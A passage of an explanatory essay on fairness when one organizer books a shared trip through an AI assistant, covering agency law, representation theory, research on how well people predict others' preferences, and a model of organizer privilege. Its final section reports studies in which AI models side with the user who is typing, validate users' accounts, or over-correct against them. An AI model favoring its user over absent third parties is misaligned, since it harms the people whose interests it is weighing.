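The friends can also approve a booking afterward. This is called ratification, and it makes the booking count as though Ana had had authority all along. A person can ratify a deal only if they know the important facts, and they have to accept the whole deal. Silence can be enough if someone who objected would be expected to speak up. If Ana posts the confirmation in the group chat with the price on it and Chloe says nothing for two weeks, Chloe has probably ratified the booking. Her silence would not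 ratify it if Ana had posted only photographs of the balcony, which leave out important facts such as the price.

Ratification explains why much informal group planning works well enough without formal authorization. It doesn't help an assistant that has to act now, because Chloe's likely approval later doesn't give the assistant authority to make a booking. Members can also approve a draft before anyone pays, which is usually better for everybody.

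A human agent may, with permission, pass part of the job to a helper, called a subagent, who then owes duties to both the agent and the original principal. The *Restatement* treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, so an AI assistant isn't legally a subagent, and its bookings count as Ana's own acts. But as with a subagent, Ana can't give the assistant authority that she doesn't have. If she may not commit Chloe to more than 150 euros, she can't authorize an assistant to do so either.

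### What the lead booker signs

Travel companies handle the problem of authority by making one person vouch for the rest. Under many British holiday companies' booking conditions, the "lead name" must be an adult and confirms that they have authority to accept the terms for everyone in the party. They are also responsible for paying the full price. The company typically deals only with them about changes, cancellations and refunds, and expects them to pass information on to the others and report any medical or access needs.

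These terms protect the company by letting it hold Ana to the contract. If Chloe drops out, Ana may have to pay Chloe's share. The terms aren't evidence that Chloe agreed to anything, because she never saw them.

They also create a problem for assistants that can complete a booking themselves. Near the payment page, there may be a box confirming that the customer has authority to book for the whole party. If the assistant ticks it, it makes a claim about Ben, Chloe and Dev that it has no way to verify. It would be reasonable for the assistant to ask Ana in plain words whether she has that authority before ticking the box, as a careful travel agent would.

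Group bookings are also difficult in law. In a 1980 House of Lords case about a land sale, Lord Wilberforce mentioned family holidays, restaurant meals for a party and taxis for a group as contracts that may call for special treatment. Under the EU's 2015 package-travel directive and the British regulations that implement it, a traveler is anyone entitled to travel under the contract, including people who didn't make it. If the booking were a package, Chloe would therefore have some rights of her own, such as transferring her place to another person with reasonable notice, but a flat on its own doesn't count as a package.

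### Delegate or trustee

Even if the group has authorized Ana, it is unclear what they have authorized her to do. She might be there to carry out their wishes, or to use her own judgment about what would be best for them.

Political theorists call someone who carries out others' wishes a delegate and someone who uses their own judgment a trustee. The classic case for the trustee is Edmund Burke's speech to the voters of Bristol in 1774, just after they elected him to Parliament. Burke told them that their wishes should carry great weight with him, but he refused to take binding instructions. He said he owed them his judgment as well as his hard work, and would betray them if he sacrificed that judgment to their opinions. The voters were not persuaded, and by 1780 he had so little support in Bristol that he withdrew from the election.

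Hanna Pitkin argued in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that someone who only follows orders isn't representing anyone, and neither is someone who regularly ignores what people want. She thought a representative should act in people's interests, have room for judgment, and have a good explanation whenever they disagree with the people they represent. She also noticed that writers' views on how much freedom a representative should have tend to depend on what they think interests are. It makes sense to leave a matter to an expert if it has a right answer that the expert can find, but nobody can decide a matter of taste or personal commitment well without consulting the person concerned.

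Pitkin's observation applies well to the lodging. Some questions have better and worse answers that Ana can find on her friends' behalf, such as which street is noisy at night, whether the host is reliable and which cancellation terms are worth paying for. But she can't learn how much Chloe can spend by researching flats. So Ana can be a trustee for the choice of street and a delegate for the budget, even within the same message.

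The trustee model doesn't justify Ana's 25 euros. It gives her more freedom, but a trustee uses her judgment for the people she represents. Ana is acting as a trustee if she picks a more expensive flat because its proper kitchen will save everyone money on restaurants, and she may be right even if Ben grumbles, but she is only pleasing herself if she picks it because she likes the view. Similarly, agency law bars an agent from using her position for her own benefit unless the principal knows the facts and agrees.

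Unlike Burke, Ana will sleep in the flat. Nobody expects her to leave out her own wishes, and a booking that ignored them would be unfair to her. She seems entitled to an equal say as one of the four, but whether doing the work entitles her to a greater say is an open question.

The assistant is Ana's delegate, with some room for judgment about how to carry out her instructions. If Ana is herself a delegate on the budget, neither she nor the assistant has much room for judgment about it.

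### Does doing the work earn extra say?

There are four decent reasons to give the organizer more than an equal say. Organizing is unpaid work, the organizer carries the financial risk, she usually knows more about the options by the end, and the others are free to object or drop out.

Somebody who spends hours planning a shared trip deserves something for it, but letting Ana shift the price in her favor is an expensive way to thank her. If we count a euro's worth of distance as equally bad for everyone, the three friends together lose 70 euros a night so that Ana can gain 25. They would do better to book a cheaper flat and give her a total of 25 euros a night, or to let her have the best bedroom and buy her dinner.

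Taking turns is another way to share the work. If the four friends each organized one of four similar trips, the prices would average out at the group's 145 euros. Ben would probably find this fair, but it wouldn't help Chloe much, since she still couldn't go on the trip that Ana booked.

If Ana is the lead booker, she takes on a real financial risk. At 163.75 euros per person a night, three nights for four people cost 1,965 euros, and 1,473.75 of that is for the other three. This gives her a strong claim to decide anything that affects her exposure. For example, she can insist on free cancellation or refuse to book until everyone has paid her. The risk doesn't entitle her to choose a more expensive flat. If anything, it favors a cheaper one, because at Ben's price of 138.75 she would be covering 225 euros less for her friends.

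The organizer's knowledge justifies giving her opinion extra weight on the things she knows about. After a week of comparing flats, she probably knows better than Ben whether the cheap one by the station is a bargain or a mistake, and he would be wise to listen to her about that. But she can't learn from comparing flats how much he values a balcony.

The strongest reason is probably that the others are free to object. Adults who let a friend book, see the result and say nothing have had a chance to object. Most people in the John Lewis survey also seemed happy with the arrangement. If the others complained later, Ana could fairly reply that they could have done the booking themselves.

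But silence, like "I don't mind", is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. Chloe may be silent because she doesn't want to tell her friends what she earns. She may also be happy for Ana to do the planning without agreeing to pay 163.75 euros. Silence is stronger evidence if the person knew the price, had time to respond and could have done so without embarrassment.

It also becomes much harder for Chloe to object or drop out once Ana has booked. Suppose the flat costs 655 euros a night in total and Ana can't cancel. Chloe can pay 163.75 a night and go over her limit, ask her friends to subsidize her, or withdraw. If she withdraws and the other three split her share, each of them pays 218.33 a night, which is about what Ana originally wanted to pay but nearly 100 euros more than Ben wanted to pay. Chloe knows that leaving will hurt Ben and Dev, so she has another reason to say nothing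 and find the money.

The simplest reply to all four reasons, and a good starting point, is that everyone on the trip has roughly the same stake in it, since they each pay a quarter and sleep there. If the remaining differences justify unequal say, some of the extra say should probably go to Chloe, who may feel the cost more than Ana does.

A group can still choose to give its organizer more say. Many groups have a rule that whoever books gets to pick, and if Ana's friends knowingly agree to it, she is entitled to everything it gives her. It would be odd for an assistant to hold her to a stricter standard than her friends do. However, the rule probably means that she picks the flat, and is unlikely to let her decide how much Chloe can afford.

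### Details and hard requirements

Most of the disagreement disappears if we separate discretion over details from power over hard requirements. Let F be the set of flats that meet every member's hard requirements:

F = { x : x breaks no member's hard requirement }

Ana may choose within F, using her own judgment and, up to a point, her own taste. She may decide details such as which of several flats to take at around 140 euros, whether to be near the river and what time to check in. Chloe's 150-euro limit and Dev's restriction on nuts define F, and Ana may go outside it only if the member whose requirement she would break agrees.

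There are good reasons to draw the line between details and hard requirements. If Ana gets a detail wrong, the disappointment is mild, everyone shares it to some extent, and the friends can make up for it next time. If she gets a hard requirement wrong, one person suffers nearly all of the harm, and a better bedroom next year won't make up for an allergic reaction. People also willingly leave details to others, which is a large part of why they are glad to have an organizer, but very few would knowingly let a friend decide whether they can eat the food.

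Respecting the line would leave Ana part of her advantage. With a ceiling of 150 euros, her booking would fall from 163.75 euros to 150, which is 70 euros from her wish instead of 56.25. The other three bookings are already below the ceiling and wouldn't change, so her privilege would fall from 25 euros to 11.25. Ben and Chloe would still pay more than they like and could reasonably complain, but all four could go.

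The obvious objection is that anyone can call a preference a hard requirement. If Chloe sees that ceilings are binding and tastes are not, she can claim that she can't pay more than 110, and Ben can claim a limit too. If everyone does this, F may be empty, and the most stubborn member gets a veto. Ana can't check her friends' bank accounts, and an assistant shouldn't try to.

This is a real drawback, but one mistake is much worse than the other. If Ana honors a spending limit that Chloe has exaggerated, the group stays somewhere a bit plainer than it needed to. If she ignores a real one, Chloe misses the trip or goes into debt. Friends who travel together repeatedly also tend to notice when someone's limits are suspiciously convenient. It seems better to take hard requirements at face value, at least until there are so many that nothing is left to book.

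Sometimes no option meets everyone's requirements, even when everyone is honest about them. Suppose Ana uses a wheelchair and the cheapest step-free flat costs 170 euros per person, 20 more than Chloe's limit. The friends could cover the difference for Chloe, go in a cheaper month, or pick another town. Ana shouldn't decide this alone just because she is the one typing, and the assistant shouldn't quietly drop whichever requirement came later in her message. The assistant can help most by telling Ana that the requirements conflict and by how much.

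The hardest case for the assistant is when Ana knows about the ceiling and tells it to book at 163.75 anyway. She may take a more expensive trip without Chloe, and the assistant shouldn't stop her, but she can't commit Chloe to paying for it. The assistant could reasonably book for three people, or reserve a flat for four that Ana can cancel for free while she talks to Chloe. It shouldn't put Chloe's name on a non-refundable booking. Dev's allergy leaves less room for compromise. If Ana says that Dev will manage and asks for the set menu with nuts in every course, the assistant shouldn't order it for him, because she can't accept that risk on his behalf.

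## How well one person can report what others want

Ana can stay within her authority only if she knows what her friends want. Even a perfectly fair assistant can't correct a mistake in her account that it has no way of noticing.

A report can be inaccurate without favoring the organizer. Suppose Ana guesses each friend's preferred price and is typically off by 20 euros, as often too high as too low. Her mistakes partly cancel, so the average of the four prices is typically off by about nine euros. That error could easily push the price over Chloe's limit, which is only five euros above the true average, but it is equally likely to lower the price. Ana's mistakes give her an advantage only if they lean toward her own taste. So we need to know both how often people misjudge those they know and in which direction.

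### Relatives and partners often guess wrong

The largest body of evidence comes from medicine. When patients can't speak for themselves, doctors ask a surrogate, usually a relative or someone the patient has named, what the patient would have wanted. To test surrogates, researchers describe an imagined situation to people who can still answer, ask them what treatment they would want, and ask their surrogates to predict the answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 scenarios, and found that surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had picked them, or when the two had already discussed the patient's wishes.

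*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a more recent review, found similar agreement, with a median of 71% and half of the results between 64% and 75%. Its evidence on talking beforehand is less discouraging. In one study it lists, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were more accurate, and in another, listening to the patient talk about their values helped. It is therefore unclear whether talking beforehand helps.

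Even 68% may flatter the surrogates. A study of stroke treatment with the same main title, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 pairs whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug. The surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients said yes, so a stranger who answered "yes" for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

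κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side says yes. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the clot-dissolving drug, pₒ is 0.96 and pₑ is about 0.951, so kappa is only 0.18. That was the highest kappa of the study's four scenarios, although raw agreement across all four was 76.5%. Similarly, Ana will be right that all her friends want hot water and a clean bathroom, but that doesn't show she knows anything about Chloe in particular.

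Studies of couples are closer to the case of choosing a holiday flat than studies of decisions about dying are. Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd (2010), in *Older but not wiser*, had 58 couples rate 40 dishes, 40 films and 38 kitchen designs on a four-point scale and then predict their partner's ratings from a separate cubicle. They predicted the exact rating 40.2% of the time, against 25% by chance, but thought they had been right 61.7% of the time. They did best on food, at 45.8%, and worst on kitchens, at 33.1%. Predicting the most common rating for every item would have been right 39.9% of the time. That comparison is a little unfair because the participants didn't know the most common ratings, but their knowledge of each other still added strikingly little.

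The task was hard because the researchers chose unusual dishes and obscure films. People's own ratings also changed. When 100 participants rated everything again six to eight weeks later, they repeated their earlier rating only 53.1% of the time, so even a perfect record of the first ratings would not have predicted the second ones well. If Ana asks her friends in March and books in May, some of their answers may already be out of date.

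Knowing someone does help in predicting what they want. Scheibehenne and colleagues cite earlier work in which the correlation between predicted and actual preferences for activities was 0.57 for couples and 0.44 for college roommates. The roommates are probably the closest match to friends who travel together. In a 1986 study by Davis, Hoch and Ragsdale, the correlation was only 0.27 when spouses predicted each other's opinions of new product ideas.

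It is less clear whether more years together help. In the study of 58 couples, older pairs together for about 41 years did worse than young pairs together for two. But Scheibehenne, Mata and Richter (2018), in *Accuracy of Food Preference Predictions in Couples*, found that predictions were slightly better in longer relationships. Their representative German sample of 2,854 people rated everyday foods such as honey, licorice and tofu sausage on a seven-point scale. The average prediction was about one point off, and another 30 years together reduced the error by only 0.15 points. The second study deserves more weight because it is much larger, but on either result, a long friendship does little to ensure that one person can predict what another wants.

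Ana's confidence is also weak evidence that she is right. The couples overestimated their own accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older adults and their partners' end-of-life wishes, cites evidence that discussing those wishes may only make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. If the same is true of holidays, talking about the trip could make Ana sound surer of what Ben wants without making her right more often.

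### Starting from one's own taste

Projection means estimating other people's wishes by starting from one's own. Davis, Hoch and Ragsdale described the predictions of the spouses they studied as anchoring and adjustment, in which a person starts from what they would want and then adjusts for what they know about the other. Ana might think that she would pay 220 euros and that Ben is more careful with money, so he would pay about 145. He would like to pay 120, so she has adjusted in the right direction but not far enough.

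The couples showed the same tendency. When partners disagreed about an item, which is when knowing the partner mattered most, participants' predictions of their partner's rating matched their own rating more often than the partner's actual rating. The figures were 37% and 34% for younger participants, and 48% and 26% for older participants.

This needn't be a bias, because if Ana has nothing else to go on, her own taste is some evidence of what people like her want. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023), in *Failures in Forecasting*, designed an experiment to rule out this explanation. Workers did either five or twenty rounds of a tedious task and then stated how much more they would do for extra pay. Predictors did the same task and guessed the workers' answers, earning more for accurate guesses. On average, they guessed accurately when they were as tired as the workers they were judging. But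 fresh predictors overestimated how much tired workers would do by about 50%, and tired predictors underestimated how much fresh workers would do by about 21%.

Some people guessed about the fresh workers twice, once while fresh and again when tired. Their second guesses were about 19% lower and less accurate, although they now knew more about the task and the workers' answers hadn't changed. Ignorance of the task doesn't explain that drop, though roughly half of the 50% error came from fresh predictors not knowing how tiresome the task would become. An organizer who has spent the evening looking at 200-euro flats may make a similar mistake about what her friends would find normal, though this is only a guess.

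Imagining another person's position may not stop people from projecting their own preferences onto them. In *Predicting consumer preferences* (2015), Hattula, Herzog and colleagues found that managers who imagined themselves as the customer let their own preferences interfere more when predicting what consumers would like. So telling Ana to put herself in Chloe's shoes may not help much, because she may imagine what she herself would want in Chloe's situation.

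Fehrler, Renerte and Wolff (2020), however, found little excessive projection in an abstract laboratory task where each participant had a randomly drawn type and had to guess someone else's. Between half and 70% of participants made the opposite mistake of ignoring what their own type implied about the other person's. It may matter that people don't have feelings about a randomly drawn type the way they do about breakfast or balconies.

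Projecting one's own views onto others can also make predictions more accurate. Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, asked people to predict the attitudes of the average married American consumer, their fellow graduate students or their spouse. He then calculated how much weight each person should have given their own view to predict most accurately. Among those predicting consumers, 63% had relied on their own view too much. But only 16% of those predicting fellow students and 24% of those predicting spouses had done so, and 65% of all participants would have been more accurate if they had relied on their own view more. Participants knew other things about the people they were judging, but had trouble picking out what was relevant and using it consistently.

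So if Ana's friends are much like her, she is probably right to start from her own taste. Her taste is a poor guide on the questions where they differ, which are the ones where the group most needs an accurate report. In the study of 58 couples, predictions were right 57% of the time when the partners agreed and 31% when they didn't.

Hoch's result also implies that the most accurate guess can still be unfair. Suppose Ana knows nothing about Ben's budget, but friends' budgets tend to be similar. Her most accurate guess will be fairly close to her own budget, and nobody could criticize her for making it. But that guess would rise if Ana wanted to spend more and wouldn't change if Ben wanted to spend less, so it gives her some of his influence.

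### What gets lost on the way to the assistant

People also fail to use what they have heard. *Why It Is So Hard to Predict Our Partner's Product Preferences* (Lerouge and Warlop, 2006) studied couples who had been together for more than two years on average. According to CBS News' *Why Our Loved Ones Hate Our Gifts*, participants predicted which bedroom furniture their partner would like, but half believed they were judging a stranger. That half tended to predict more accurately.

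In other experiments, participants learned their partner's real opinion after each prediction. Lerouge and Warlop found that participants took in this information but didn't use it for later predictions, relying instead on older, less relevant knowledge. Similarly, Ana might read Chloe's message about her rent going up and still describe her as the friend who loves a nice hotel. The finding is hard to reconcile with the studies in which people predicted partners better than strangers. One possible explanation is that couples see each other eat every day but rarely discuss wardrobes, so their knowledge of each other is more useful for some predictions than for others.

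Omissions are probably worse in practice than these studies suggest. Researchers asked participants for a prediction about every item on a list, so nobody could leave an item out. Ana has no such list. She writes a message about a flat and doesn't think of Dev's nut allergy, even if he once told her about it. She could still score perfectly in an experiment that measured only the accuracy of what she wrote.

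Politeness can keep the organizer from learning what others want. In research by Liu and Min, described by the American Marketing Association, people who asked a friend where to eat usually wanted a definite answer, but the friend usually didn't give one. Alixandra Barasch, who worked with Kim and colleagues on the studies of hidden preferences, said in University of Colorado Boulder's *Should we see Barbie or Oppenheimer* (2023) that people who claim to have no preference want to be nice, or don't care much, and think they are making the other person's life easier. But Kim and colleagues found that saying "no preference" made the decision harder and made the chooser like the other person less, which the people who said it didn't expect.

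Ana can hear how Ben says "I don't mind", but the assistant gets only the words. If it takes them literally, it might leave Ben out and average the other three prices, which gives 153.33 euros instead of 145. The result is above Chloe's limit even though Ana reported exactly what Ben said, without any projection.

It seems to help if people say what they don't want. *I'd Like Anything But Anchovies* (Wang and Donnelly, 2024) found that choosers had an easier time deciding when the other person ruled out an unappealing option. The paper's explanation is that choosers then assumed the other person was more like them. That assumption could backfire here. If Ben says "anything but a hostel", Ana may decide that he shares her taste in general and project more of her own preferences onto him about everything else.

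Summaries also tend to drop how strongly people feel. Suppose Ana and Dev each prefer a flat with a balcony by one point out of ten, while Ben and Chloe each prefer a quieter flat by four. "Two for the balcony, two for the quiet one" is a true summary, but it makes a clear case for the quieter flat look like a tie, which Ana gets to break. Chloe's spending limit can disappear in the same way if "I can't go above 150" becomes "Chloe would rather keep it cheap".

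Orhun and Urminsky's *Conditional Projection* examines how people judge the strength of someone's preference when they already know that person's choice. A voter may know that a colleague supports McCain over Obama without knowing whether he detests Obama or nearly likes him, and her own opinions of the candidates can affect her guess. Similarly, Ana may know that Chloe would pick the cheaper flat but misjudge how strongly she prefers it. However, in both of Scheibehenne's studies, people predicted strong preferences better than weak ones, so they don't always misjudge strength.

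An organizer can also lie about what the others want, but none of these errors requires it.

### Organizers choosing restaurants

In most of these studies, one person predicts what one other person wants. A test of MyFoodGRS, a restaurant finder for organizers, came much closer to Ana's situation. The organizer enters which of ten food categories, such as pasta, fish and salad, each member likes. A restaurant's score for a member is its TripAdvisor rating if its menu has a dish in at least one category the member likes, and zero otherwise. The system ranks restaurants by their average score across the group.

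The system has two aids for organizers. The first helps them recall or guess what a member likes by predicting two likely categories from the member's nationality, age, gender and favorite cuisines. When no restaurant suits everyone, the second suggests further categories that a member might accept, using patterns such as people who like pasta often liking pizza.

In the 2024 test, the system formed 60 groups of two to five from 95 participants, so members didn't necessarily know each other. Every member played the organizer and independently chose a restaurant for the group, using a version of the system with the recall aid, the conflict aid, both, or neither. The developers also varied how much organizers saw about the others. Some saw only age, gender and nationality, some also saw favorite cuisines, and some saw preferred food categories as well.

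Members then rated one another's choices, producing 492 ratings. The developers measured each member's loss as how far the organizer's choice rated below the best restaurant the member would have picked alone. They also asked how well each restaurant suited the group as a whole.

Organizers with both aids made significantly better choices, on both measures, than organizers with neither. They also did better than those with only the recall aid. The abstract credits both aids, but the recall aid alone brought no significant gain. Organizers with only the conflict aid left members with smaller losses than those with only the recall aid, though the ratings for the group as a whole didn't differ significantly. In this test, help with reconciling members' wishes seems to have been more useful than help with guessing them.

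More surprisingly, how much organizers knew about the others made no significant difference. One would expect an organizer who can see that a member likes fish to choose better than one who knows only that he is 21 and Bosnian. The developers suggest that the variants made up for missing information in different ways. The coarseness of the ten categories may also matter, since most restaurants serve something from several of them. The 12 combinations of variant and information had only about 41 ratings each, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect, and it doesn't show that Ana can skip finding out what her friends want.

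Because every member took a turn as organizer, the design is almost a swap test. But organizers in the same group could have different aids and information, and the developers compared variants of the system, not what each member gained by organizing. The participants were mostly students, with an average age of 21. Real friends would know more about each other and probably have more similar tastes.

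A follow-up, *Anticipating Eating Preferences in Group Decision Making* (2024), investigated why the recall aid had failed. The prediction model and the amount of data it learned from were apparently not to blame. A user study seemed to confirm that the task itself was too hard, because nobody can accurately predict what someone likes to eat from their demographics and favorite cuisine.

Today's assistants are far more capable than that model, but they can't infer much about Ben's tastes from his age and nationality if those facts contain little information about them. They can still make sensible guesses about what most people want. Both studies by Scheibehenne found that people predicted widely shared tastes better than unusual ones. General knowledge can therefore help an assistant rule out an unpopular dish such as fermented herring, but it can't reveal a spending limit that Chloe has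 told nobody about.

### How projection moves the price

A simple model shows how projection turns into organizer privilege. Write *a* for the organizer's preferred price and pⱼ for the preferred price of absent member j. Suppose that projection moves each report a fraction k of the way from the member's wish toward the organizer's:

rⱼ = (1 − k) · pⱼ + k · a

If k is 0, every report is exact. If k is 1, the organizer simply attributes her own wish to everyone. An impartial assistant averages the organizer's price and the n − 1 reports, which gives

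(1/n) · (a + Σ rⱼ) = [(1 + (n − 1)k)/n] · a + [(1 − k)/n] · Σ pⱼ

The coefficient of *a* is the organizer's effective weight, the share of influence her own wish has on the final choice, including the effect of all distortions. Each absent member's effective weight is (1 − k)/n.

If k = 0.25, a value chosen for illustration, Ana reports 145 euros for Ben, 130 for Chloe, and 160 for Dev, when they actually want 120, 100, and 140. With her own 220, the average is 163.75 euros. Her effective weight is (1 + 3 × 0.25)/4 = 0.4375, and each friend's is 0.1875. Ana therefore has more than twice as much influence as any of the others, even though the assistant weights all four figures equally and calculates the average correctly. If the assistant also favored her, her influence would be greater still.

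The same model produced the other prices in the earlier swap test. It simplifies to moving the price a fraction k of the way from the true average to the organizer's wish. Ana's wish is 75 euros above the average of 145, so when k is a quarter, the price is 18.75 euros above the average.

| k | Ana's effective weight | Price when Ana organizes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25 | €145.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.325 | €152.50 |
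| 0.25 | 0.4375 | €163.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | €182.50 |
| 1 | 1 | €220.00 |

Unlike random mistakes, projection doesn't cancel out as the group grows, because every report leans toward the organizer's own preference. If k is the weight her preference gets in each report about someone else, she has 1 + (n − 1)k times an equal share of the influence in a group of n. With k = 0.25, that is 1.75 times for a group of four and 3.25 times for a group of ten. In a very large group, her share of the influence approaches k, even though an equal share would be close to zero.

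k differs from friend to friend, so the organizer's weight is actually (1 + Σkⱼ)/n. If Chloe texts Ana that she would like to pay 100 euros, and Ana includes that figure in her message but still guesses for Ben and Dev, the price falls to 156.25 euros, which Chloe still can't afford. Texting her limit would have been more useful, because an assistant can treat a limit as binding instead of averaging it. If Ana instead guesses for Chloe and Dev, and the assistant leaves Ben out because he doesn't mind, the price is 170 euros.

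The best clue to the size of k comes from a large German study by Scheibehenne and colleagues. They found that each extra point of difference between partners' ratings went with about 0.2 points more prediction error, after adjusting for how strong and how unusual the preferences were. If projection caused all of that extra error, k would be at least about 0.2, since random mistakes hide part of projection's effect. But they didn't set out to estimate k, and differences between partners can cause errors in other ways.

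The other studies are harder to convert into a value of k. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch's 21% and 50% measure how far off the guesses were, not what fraction of the gap between predictor and worker they covered. Fehrler and colleagues' result suggests that k is near zero for abstract tasks. k can even be negative. If Ana hears "I don't mind", suspects that Ben wants something very different from what she wants, and guesses 110 euros, she has moved his report away from her own wish.

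So 0.25 seems a reasonable guess for k when Ana hasn't asked a friend, but far too high when she copies the friend's figure from a message. Nobody seems to have measured k for prices among friends, let alone for someone briefing an assistant. For Chloe, the exact value hardly matters, because the price exceeds her limit whenever k is above 0.067.

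## Whether assistants favor the person they are talking to

The calculation that put Ana's booking at 163.75 euros assumed that the assistant gave equal weight to all four prices in her message. A real assistant might give Ana's own preferred price more weight because she is the one typing. The booking price would then rise further, and it would rise even if she had described her friends perfectly.

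Most research on sycophancy deals with cases that affect only the user, such as a chatbot praising a weak poem. In a group booking, if the assistant favors Ana on price, Ben, Chloe and Dev lose out. Few experiments involve this kind of conflict, and the most useful ones are about bets and quarrels rather than trips.

### How an assistant learns to agree

The usual explanation starts with the ratings that developers use in training. People tend to like replies that agree with them, and if raters choose such replies even slightly more often, the assistant learns to agree, whether or not any rater intends it.

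Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, looked for the pattern in datasets of this kind. Among answers to 1,445 requests for advice, 38% of the replies that raters preferred validated the user's feelings or point of view, compared with 33% of those they rejected. Preferred replies were also more often vague where a clear answer was possible (58% compared with 54%). Training can exaggerate even small gaps like these if they hold across many pairs. However, raters did not significantly favor replies that accepted the user's description of the situation, which is the behavior that would matter most if Ana writes that everyone is fine with 160 euros.

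Newer evidence suggests that the ratings contribute less to sycophancy than previously thought. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. When the models had only been trained to predict text, between 41% and 53% of their replies to the ELEPHANT questions were sycophantic. After they had also been trained on example replies, but before any preference training, the figure was between 75% and 84%. Across the three models and three benchmarks, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

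These models have at most eight billion parameters, and the large companies may train theirs differently. Some of the example replies may also come from older models trained on ratings, so human approval could still have an indirect effect. But the result weakens the argument that a single approval score explains why assistants side with their users. Much of this tendency may come from thousands of examples of a helpful assistant talking to one person.

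### Bets between friends

Ben Natan and Tsur designed their experiment so that any gain for the user is a loss for a friend. They took 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions, and paired the correct answer to each with a tempting wrong one. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Mistral Large and a Gemini 2.5 model (the abstract calls it Pro and the methods section calls it Flash). Newer models have replaced all four, so the results are now historical, but the design is still the best available for testing whether assistants favor the user.

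Ben Natan and Tsur first asked the questions directly, and the models got between 81.5% and 87.5% right. Next, the user described a bet between two friends, one of whom had given the correct answer, and the model had to name the winner. The researchers asked about every bet in both orders and repeated each version 50 times in fresh sessions, which gave 10,000 answers per model. A model could make mistakes and still be impartial if it named each friend the winner half the time. Claude and GPT-4o passed this test. Gemini and Mistral favored whichever friend was mentioned second, deviating from the expected result by 6.95% and 3.11% respectively.

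The user then became one of the two people betting. Each bet now had four versions, because the user could be right or wrong and could come first or last. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model declared the user the winner.

| Version of the bet | Correct result | Claude | Mistral | GPT-4o | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User right, user's claim first | 100 | 81.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 89.0 |
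| User right, user's claim last | 100 | 83.9 | 89.0 | 85.2 | 99.0 |
| User wrong, user's claim first | 0 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 17.9 | 12.5 |
| User wrong, user's claim last | 0 | 4.8 | 7.0 | 24.5 | 23.9 |
| **Average** | **50** | **43.1** | **45.3** | **53.0** | **56.1** |

GPT-4o and Gemini favored the user. Gemini awarded the user about 18% of the bets the friend had won, but awarded the friend only 6% of the bets the user had won. Claude and Mistral tended to favor the friend. Claude ruled against the user on about 17% of the bets the user had won, but against the friend on only about 3% of the bets the friend had won.

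Two of the four models over-corrected against the person they were talking to. Ben Natan and Tsur call this "moral remorse", though they don't claim that the models have intentions. They speculate that human raters rewarded fairness strongly enough to make the models over-correct.

The over-correction disappeared in another pair of tests that used the same facts but involved no bet, so nobody stood to lose. The user reported having answered a friend's question and asked "Am I right?", or reported the friend's answer and asked whether the friend was right. None of the models leaned against the user, and three of the four favored the user significantly.

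This contrast probably matters more for Ana than the averages do. Her request, "Find us somewhere lovely for the four of us, around 200 euros each", doesn't mention that anyone will lose out. A model that favors the user less only when the prompt shows harm to someone else may not do so here. It might if Ana adds that Chloe was hoping to pay 100.

All four models were also more likely to accept a claim that came last, although for GPT-4o the difference was not significant when the user was right. When the user was wrong, Gemini accepted the user's claim in 12.5% of runs if it came first and 23.9% if it came last. This bias doesn't favor users as such, but the organizer decides the order of her message. An assistant might pick a different flat for "I'd love a balcony, Ben doesn't mind and Chloe wants it cheap" than for "Chloe wants it cheap, Ben doesn't mind and I'd love a balcony". Researchers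 who run a swap test without varying the order could easily mistake this bias for favoritism.

The 50 repetitions of each question make the experiment look more precise than it is. Ben Natan and Tsur used the setting at which a model varies its answers least, so repeating a question mostly produced the same answer. The evidence is closer to 100 questions than to 5,000, and another 100 questions might move the averages by more than the significance tests suggest. The direction of each model's lean is more believable than its exact size.

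### Both sides of the same quarrel

ELEPHANT, the benchmark by Cheng, Yu and colleagues, includes a test based on real conflicts. On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", people describe something they did and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. The researchers took 1,591 posts whose writers the readers had cleared, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's point of view. A model then read each version separately and had to say whether the writer was at fault. Its score is the share of pairs in which it cleared both writers:

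S = (1/N) · Σ s(pᵢ) · s(pᵢ′)

N is the number of pairs, pᵢ is the original post and pᵢ′ is the retold one. s is 1 if the model clears the writer and 0 if it doesn't, so a pair counts only if the model clears the writer in both posts. On average, the 11 models did this in 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 40% for GPT-4o. The seven open models were all between 49% and 68%.

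In the swap test's terms, the bets use fixed reports. The model reads both claims every time, so if it favors one side, the cause must be who is speaking or the order of the claims. These quarrels use free reports, so the account changes along with the user. A model that finds each writer blameless may be favoring its user, or it may be judging fairly from two one-sided stories.

Another result in the same paper suggests that whose account the model reads matters more than who the user is. When the researchers rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the writer was no longer the user, GPT-4o still cleared both sides in 35% of pairs, down from 40%. The rate barely changed for two Llama models, going from 68% to 64% in one and from 67% to 68% in the other. GPT-4o's tone changed much more, with validation of both sides falling from 69% of pairs to 29%. Much of what ELEPHANT counts as siding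 with the user may therefore be siding with the person whose account the model has read. The distinction makes little practical difference for Chloe, because Ana is both the user and the only person who has given the assistant an account.

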